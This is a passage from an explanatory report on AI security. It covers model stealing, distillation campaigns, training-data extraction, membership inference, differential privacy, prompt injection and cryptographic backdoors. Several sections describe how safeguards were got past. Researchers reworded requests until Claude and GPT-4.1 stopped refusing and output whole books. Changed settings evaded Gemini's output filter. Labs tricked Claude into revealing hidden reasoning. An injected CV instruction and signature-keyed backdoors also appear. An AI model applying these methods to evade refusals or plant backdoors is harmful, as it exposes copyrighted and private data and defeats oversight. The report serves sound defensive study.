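OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five models and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team kept two of the widths secret at OpenAI's request.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying W | Typical error per weight |
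|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Secret | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Secret | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

The team measured the errors after comparing the copy with the real weights to choose the best G. In tests on open models, random weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02.

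The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although the width gives a rough idea of a model's total size. They also saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because they aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this limit to what the outputs reveal, rather than to researchers not having found the right method yet.

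After Carlini's team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their programming interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The experiment is therefore evidence about their services in early 2024, not today.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to predict them token by token. The developer needs only the text of the answers, so hiding the teacher's probability scores doesn't prevent distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but many forbid customers to distill those models into competing products.

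The most valuable text to copy is often the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because the student model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. Providers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how several Chinese laboratories tried to recover it. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Claude returns an encoded reference to its hidden reasoning with an answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

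### The campaigns alleged in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their access behind other companies' routing services, according to the passages quoted by Just Security and by Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Those passages do not give the number of accounts or exchanges.

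Anthropic published figures 11 days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and made further accusations in June and September. The June figures come from a letter to US lawmakers that Uren (2026) describes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

| Accusation | Company | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three companies |
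| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | See above |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million in 45 days | Over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Not given |
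| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so they can't simply be added. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a resale service to collect such conversations.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). China's commerce ministry said similar accusations from US agencies had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's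 *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

### What the evidence shows

Anthropic can see the accounts, payments and prompts in its own logs, but outsiders can't check most of its claims. It has published some specific details, saying for instance that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

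The number of exchanges overstates the amount of training data. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its Kimi model's, while saving at least some of them for training. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

In September, three US agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development. But at least some of its details must be wrong, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and both came out later.

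The suspected copies' own answers are another kind of evidence. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This fits the White House's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, but doesn't prove it, because the public web also contains many of Claude's answers and a model could pick up the name there. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had criticised the lack of evidence for the accusation.

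Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation improved any of these models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The evidence that these companies used Claude on a large scale without permission is much stronger than the evidence that their models depend on it.

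### Attack or breach of terms

Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method. It calls a campaign illicit if someone covertly copies a model's abilities on an industrial scale without permission, and says such campaigns typically rely on fraud. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood describes the campaigns as both attacks and violations of the companies' terms of service.

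Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told China's Global Times that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' work without permission. It is fair to call these companies inconsistent, but that doesn't settle whether distilling a competitor's model is acceptable.

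The dispute is easier to judge if one separates the copying from the means of access. A customer who pays under their own name and trains a rival model on the answers has broken a contract, but the service has worked as designed. Using stolen credit cards or another company's access keys is fraud, whatever the answers are for. Recovering reasoning that the provider hid also defeats a technical safeguard, so it can reasonably be called an attack. Buying saved conversations from a reseller is harder to classify, because the buyer may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

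The label matters less to an engineer, since the provider loses the same thing in each case, but it does affect the remedy. A provider can close an account for breaking its terms, while punishing a company abroad requires a government's help.

### What the defences cost honest users

Rate limits, which can also slow down evasion attacks, work badly against someone with thousands of accounts. In the June accusation against Alibaba, the average was

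28.8 million / (25,000 × 45 days) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A per-account limit low enough to stop this would make the service useless to many ordinary customers. At Alibaba's later peak, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. A limit might catch that, but it could also stop a programmer whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests a day. The OWASP AI Exchange also suggests a cap on total use across all accounts, which would slow honest users as well as attackers. It warns against limits that could block urgent uses such as emergency dispatch.

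Less detailed outputs work better against the theft of the last layer. Removing the option to bias token scores would stop Carlini's attack, but developers use this option to control the form of a model's answers. Preventing them from using the bias and seeing probabilities in the same request restricts them less and makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the probabilities completely doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker can work out the scores by adjusting the bias until the model's chosen token changes. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when probabilities are visible.

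A provider can defend against distillation by hiding the model's reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the saved text less useful for training but also gives honest users less to check. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that precede the model's reasoning. This may inconvenience developers who edit long conversations for good reasons.

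The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Account screening looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and similar prompts across many accounts. It can find a campaign that would not be visible in any single account, but even an accurate detector will flag many innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts will be honest.

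Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity. Honest users give up some privacy when they do this, and anyone who fails the check loses their account. Uren describes a grey market that gets around these checks by using fake documents or recruiting real people in low-income countries to complete them. Its customers include students, professors and hobbyists in China, who may pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Some resellers save these customers' conversations and sell them for distillation, so a laboratory can obtain the answers without opening its own account.

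Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text a model generates. For example, the software can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token, then slightly favour one half. In ordinary text, about 500 of every 1,000 tokens come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 would be very strong evidence of the watermark. Researchers have found that a student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a trace of the pattern, which could help a provider show that its model was copied.

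But a watermark can't prevent copying, and rewriting the answers before training on them weakens it. Watermarking also changes the model's word choice for every user. In code, where often only one token is correct, the provider must accept either a weaker watermark or more mistakes. Anthropic doesn't list watermarking among its measures against distillation.

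## Use-time recovery of training data

Distillation copies a model's abilities, but an attacker may instead want its training text, which can include copyrighted books and personal details. A language model memorises some of this text, meaning that its weights encode particular passages as well as general patterns. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets the model to output those passages. They come from the model's weights, unlike the text leaked from live conversations described earlier.

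### Why a model stores passages word for word

A model can use grammar and general knowledge to predict the next token in ordinary prose, but it can reliably predict the digits of a phone number only by storing them.

The probability of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, the chance of getting them all right is

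0.5^50 ≈ 1 in 10^15

If training raises the probability of each token to 0.99, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. A model therefore reproduces a long passage reliably only if it gives almost every token a probability close to 1.

Repeated passages are easier to extract because training adjusts the weights towards a passage each time it appears. A passage that appears once has little influence among billions of others, while a famous novel may appear in many copies and quotations. A larger model also has more weights in which to store text. In earlier experiments, extraction rose consistently with both repetition and model size, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

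Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public training dataset. They gave each model the first 50 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model completed 10.9 per cent of the passages exactly, and an older 7-billion-parameter Gemma model completed 13.6 per cent. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that size affects memorization.

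### Whole books from commercial models

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues used a simple, repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT output training data. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, that exactly matched text OpenAI had probably trained on. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues report that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. They themselves recovered whole books.

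Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books, chosen mostly because an open model had memorised them heavily. Eleven were under US copyright. The team gave each model a short passage from a book's opening and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team altered the request until a version worked.

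To measure recovery, the team's software looked for runs of words that the book and the output shared in the same order. It joined runs separated by only a few words and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the share of the book's words in the remaining passages. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
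|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Claude also produced at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. All four models failed at the first step with *The Duchess War* and with a novel published after their training, which the team had included as a check.

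The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised, because the team used different settings for each one and usually reported its best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the team recovered more text by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals. GPT-4.1's low score is therefore partly due to its safeguards.

The experiment matters mainly as evidence that commercial models store long passages and that their safeguards don't reliably stop users from extracting them, since there are easier ways to pirate a novel than spending $120 on an AI service. It is weaker evidence about private documents, which usually appear far less often in training data than *Harry Potter*.

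### Memorised or merely predictable

A good model can sometimes predict the end of a sentence that was not in its training data. To measure how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

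This difference is central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper reporting that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words. The researchers also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained, and prompted the models with detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of a book the models had memorised. Cooper accepts that some of the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal more.

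A model can also memorise text that nobody could practically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave to 50-token passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to passages from a later book by the same author. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3 per cent of it word for word.

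### Was this record in the training set?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The answer alone can reveal a diagnosis, as with the rare-disease study mentioned earlier.

An attacker can test whether a record was in the training data by measuring the model's loss on it, since models usually predict their training text better than other text. But some text is easy for any model to predict. In stronger attacks, the attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more.

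The average accuracy of such a test can be misleading. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 patients' records, of which 100 were in the training set, and can choose between two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Training records caught | 60% | 5% |
| False alarms among other records | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 60% | 52.5% |
| Training records flagged | 60 | 5 |
| Other records flagged | 3,960 | about 1 |
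| Share of flagged records that are correct | 1.5% | 83% |

Test B's average accuracy is barely better than chance, but it identifies five patients in the training data with reasonable certainty. The attacker learns almost nothing about any particular patient from Test A. Researchers therefore report how many training records a test correctly identifies when it produces very few false positives.

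Researchers also measure membership inference attacks by their AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random other record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test one of the strongest known attacks. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained with one pass through a typical amount of data. More passes through the same data made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

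The attack used 128 reference models for each target model, which would be prohibitively expensive against a leading commercial model. Cheaper attacks are usually weaker, so membership inference currently looks like a limited threat to large models trained on their data only once.

Fine-tuning is riskier because developers often repeat a small dataset several times. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), an attack on a model trained until it had nearly memorised its data reached an AUC of 0.876. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee that an attacker can identify individual records. One of the better results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an AUC of about 0.72 but caught only 5 per cent of training records at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. On the patient list, that attack would flag about 5 training records and 99 others.

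Membership inference and extraction don't necessarily expose the same records. Of the 1,000 examples that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 actually were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

### Deduplication and output filters

Deduplication should reduce memorisation because repetition is one of its main causes. Models almost never memorise a passage that appears only once, according to Diwan and colleagues. But finding every copy is difficult. Small changes in wording or formatting can hide a copy from an exact search, and a passage quoted on many different pages can survive deduplication, as the poisoned web comments described earlier did.

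When the model answers, an output filter can compare the answer with a collection of protected text and block long matches. Google's service had a safeguard of this kind, and in early runs it stopped returning text from Gemini after several requests. Ahmed and colleagues got around it by changing the settings and the wording of their requests. Shorter answers were enough to avoid Claude's refusals.

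A stricter filter could look for near matches and check whole conversations instead of single answers, but it would also block more legitimate quotations. The passages remain in the weights, so a filter on the developer's service gives no protection once someone has a copy of the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

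Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result, such as a model that reveals a certain phone number, to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy.

Suppose ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore. Since e^2 is about 7.4, a result that has a 1 per cent chance when a record is left out of the training data has at most a 7.4 per cent chance when it is included. By the same limit, a membership inference test with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent can identify at most 0.074 per cent of training records, so Test B could not identify 5 per cent of them.

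To achieve this, developers usually limit how much each example can change the weights, then add random noise to every update. The guarantee covers anything an attacker later does with the model, even if they ask unlimited questions or have the weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats protection against attackers who have the weights as a mismatch for commercial services, which expose only outputs, and explores adding noise when the model generates text instead.

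### What privacy cost VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10). The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with a newer Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
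|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), an announcement by two of the model's developers, puts the model about five years behind models trained without privacy protections. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from other improvements in Gemma 3.

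VaultGemma's largest loss in the table, relative to Gemma 3's score, is in general knowledge. This makes sense because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few places much like a private detail. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and used another language model to check the claims. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's. Where VaultGemma lacked a fact, it often made a false statement instead of leaving the detail out.

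Ramesh and colleagues also trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts. The model learned none of them when ε was about 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 training passes. VaultGemma learned some facts with a lower ε, but it had far more data and trained on very large batches, which reduces the effect of the noise.

Google tested about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and detected no memorisation. But when Diwan and colleagues tested the model on their frequently repeated passages, it completed 7.6 per cent exactly, not far below the 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2. They couldn't confirm that every passage was in VaultGemma's training data, and some may have been predictable. However, one of the exact completions was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which a model can't work out from the first half.

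This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. With seven copies, the limit on the change in probability grows from a factor of e^2 to a factor of e^14 (about 1.2 million), which is practically no protection. The protection weakens in the same way for a person whose address appears on many web pages. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where developers can tell whose data it is, but text from the public web rarely comes with that information.

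## Whether the target is learned behaviour or code

If VaultGemma has memorised someone's address, Google can't search the program for the line that stores it and delete that line, because the address is in the weights. Some writers on AI security make a broader claim along these lines: attacks on AI target what a model has learned, whereas ordinary attacks target code. The argument has three steps:

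1. Training determines a model's behaviour by setting its weights. Programmers don't write the behaviour as rules.
2. An attacker can therefore change or copy the behaviour without touching any code.
3. So there is often no faulty line of code to patch.

Nobody disputes how training works, but every model in use also depends on ordinary software. The other two steps hold for only some attacks.

### Flaws without a faulty line

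*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter's report to policymakers for Harvard's Belfer Center, distinguishes attacks on AI from ordinary security flaws. Ordinary flaws usually come from a programmer's or user's mistake, he wrote, which someone can find and correct. AI attacks exploit the way models learn. A model picks up patterns that are easy to disrupt, depends entirely on its data, and is so hard to interpret that its owner may not be able to tell an attack from poor performance. Even a model trained on clean data with sound algorithms is open to attack.

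Comiter thought this also changed the debate about secrecy. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it to the maker to be fixed, or keep it secret to use as a weapon. He argued that the weakness behind AI attacks is already common knowledge and has no known fix.

His opening example was a terrorist who uses a few pieces of tape to make self-driving cars misread a stop sign. Published sign attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on real cars, so a weakness that is impossible to patch can still be hard to exploit.

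The UK National Cyber Security Centre published a more specific version of the argument in December 2025, in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as Vassilev and colleagues do, but David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix.

SQL injection works when a website's program pastes what a visitor types, such as a name, straight into a database command. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap for the name and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

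A language model does not separate instructions from data. In an example from David C, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, and the model receives it in the same stream as the recruiter's instructions. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He recommends that they use ordinary software to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds, and avoid language models where the remaining risk is too high.

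In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in general. Ordinary software is largely predictable because programmers write its rules, even if they make mistakes. An AI model, however, can misbehave on an input very similar to one it handled properly in testing.

### Patterns that people can't see

Comiter noted that nobody fully understood what patterns neural networks learn, or why those patterns are so brittle. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these patterns are useful, so a network that learns them is doing what its developers trained it to do.

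"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any calculation that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most harmful small change allowed to each image. If the average is 0.5 and the attacker can shift f by 1 in either direction, the average can drop to −0.5. A feature that helped with ordinary images then points to the wrong answer on average.

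To test whether networks rely on such features, the team gave each training picture in CIFAR-10 a random new label, then altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "cat". The team trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

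One objection was that the alterations might have added faint traces of features that people can also see. A stricter version of the experiment addressed this by giving every picture in a category the same wrong label, for example by labelling all dogs as frogs. A network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and fail the test. A network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7 per cent. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

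This supports the claim that there is often nothing to patch, since the weakness comes partly from patterns that make the network accurate. It would also help explain why the defended models in Bunzel's comparison were less accurate on ordinary pictures than the undefended ones.

But it isn't the whole explanation, because some altered images seem to exploit quirks of a single network. Preetum Nakkiran made images that fooled one network without fooling others trained in the same way. Networks trained on such images learned almost nothing useful, scoring 11.3 and 7.8 per cent when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist.

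To measure how often attacks exploit quirks of a single network, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured how much the altered images changed the output of four others. They compared this with the effect of replacing a real picture from one category with one from another. When the attacker could change each colour value by only one brightness step, 64.3 per cent of the successful images had less than a tenth of that effect on the other networks. With eight steps, only 0.2 per cent did. Weak attacks therefore mostly exploited quirks, while stronger ones exploited patterns that the networks shared. A training method that favours weights that still work well when changed slightly reduced the 64.3 per cent to 27.8 per cent, so developers can remove some of the quirks by training differently.

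Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns are as useful as ordinary features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the problem arises because networks pack more features into a layer than it can keep separate. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two ideas by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features, which leaves fewer to pack. All these explanations locate the weakness in what the network has learned rather than in a programming mistake.

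### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A patch also requires someone to find the fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that finding it can be practically impossible. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it sell applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

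One of Goldwasser and colleagues' methods works with any classifier. The company adds a routine that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer. This backdoor is closer to added code than to learned behaviour. If secure digital signatures exist, nobody without the private key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The bank might still notice the routine if it examined the model's internals, because the method is not designed to hide it there.

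Their other main method withstands inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to a small network that computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. The company is supposed to draw the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company instead chooses each gᵢ so that multiplying it by a secret key k gives roughly a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts every inner bracket by about a half, apart from whole numbers, which make no difference to a cosine. Since

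cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

every term changes sign, and so does the answer. To anyone without the key, the numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling the difference would require an efficient solution to mathematical problems about lattices that cryptographers assume to be hard.

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random, whereas developers of large language models train all the layers. The 2022 paper leaves open whether this kind of backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also steal the key by subtracting one from the other. Most importantly, the attacker has to be the company that trains the model, since the method depends on controlling the random numbers.

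*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Their attack works only if training teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could use the same training to learn that rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

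Kaneko's result is of limited help to a defender because it concerns working out a trigger rule from examples of triggers, and a company that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have those examples. The proof doesn't show that the company could detect the backdoor.

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. Their example is an untrusted program that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number r and has the program compute x + r, then y − r, then the sum of the two results, in which r cancels out. The chance of an error in any of the three steps is at most about 45 per cent, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer is very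 likely to give the right sum. An attacker can't target a particular x and y, because the program never receives them together.

Similar methods provably work for models when the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a linear function. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to questions people ask a chatbot follow such patterns.

### Attacks that change code or nothing at all

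Several of the earlier attacks targeted code. GPUBreach ruined image classifiers by altering a shared library, without changing the classifiers' weights. A malicious pickle file runs its commands before the model processes any input. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM used a stolen credential to publish malicious code, which would have worked just as well in a library unrelated to AI.

Other attacks change neither the code nor the model. Whisper Leak identifies the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Someone who copies a model's weights from a server steals learned behaviour, but through an ordinary break-in. An attacker can also copy a system through its answers even if the system hasn't learned anything. For example, a competitor could reconstruct a shop's table of delivery charges by entering enough addresses.

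Nor is the lack of a patch peculiar to AI, since the weakness behind Rowhammer is in the memory chips themselves.

EchoLeak shows why "patch" needs a careful definition. Engineers could close the route by which the data left without retraining the model, but Microsoft's fix left the model's underlying weakness in place. OpenAI and Google also avoided retraining when they changed their interfaces after Carlini's team copied the last layer of a model. In these cases, reporting the attack made a difference, contrary to what Comiter expected.

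### AI as ordinary software

Some security engineers think the emphasis on learned behaviour distracts from more common problems. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 post from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Lai and Spring say that AI "is a type of software system" and that its makers should meet the same security standards as other software makers. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, argued that the vulnerability is in the AI system, not the model.

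Many ordinary failures support this view. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorted security problems that developers had reported in AI projects and found 945 in the system and software category, including 229 that involved code execution. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models to more than 5,000 software repositories. Developers often used these models without checking a hash or the model's origin, and some had explicitly turned off safeguards.

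Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,130 AI-related entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for 2025, or 4.42 per cent of that year's total. However, such a catalogue will mostly contain flaws that someone can describe and fix, so it won't include a backdoor that nobody has noticed or a distillation campaign that uses a service as designed. *Position* (2024) argues that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is bound to fail because the problems are fundamentally different.

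None of these studies measures what share of actual incidents were ordinary software failures. It is plausible that most were, especially as attackers can reuse methods that already work. But the available counts would probably suggest this even if it were false.

### What each attack exploited

The table classifies the eight cases by what the attacker changed or took, where the weakness was, and what repaired or limited it.

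| Case | What the attacker changed or took | Where the weakness was | Repair or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training documents | Changed the weights through the training text | Training | Corrective training weakened some backdoors; checks on commands limit the harm |
| Tampered models and packages | Changed weights, or added malicious code | The supplier or file format | Verified originals; safetensors; removal of bad releases |
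| Bit flips in GPU memory | Changed weights or library code in memory | Hardware, and a driver in GPUBreach | Clean copies; error correction; separate GPUs |
| Runtime leaks | Took conversation topics or weights | Network traffic or access to servers | Padding; access controls; limits on outgoing data |
| Altered images | Changed only the input | Learned patterns | Adversarial training, for small changes |
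| Instructions in an email | Changed the input and took private data | The model's handling of text, and the software around it | Microsoft closed the route out; the model's weakness remained |
| Copying through answers | Took one layer, or a model's abilities | The interface; for distillation, normal use of the service | Interface changes against layer theft; only partial limits on distillation |
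| Recovery of training data | Took memorised text | Learned weights | Deduplication and differential privacy in training; output filters |

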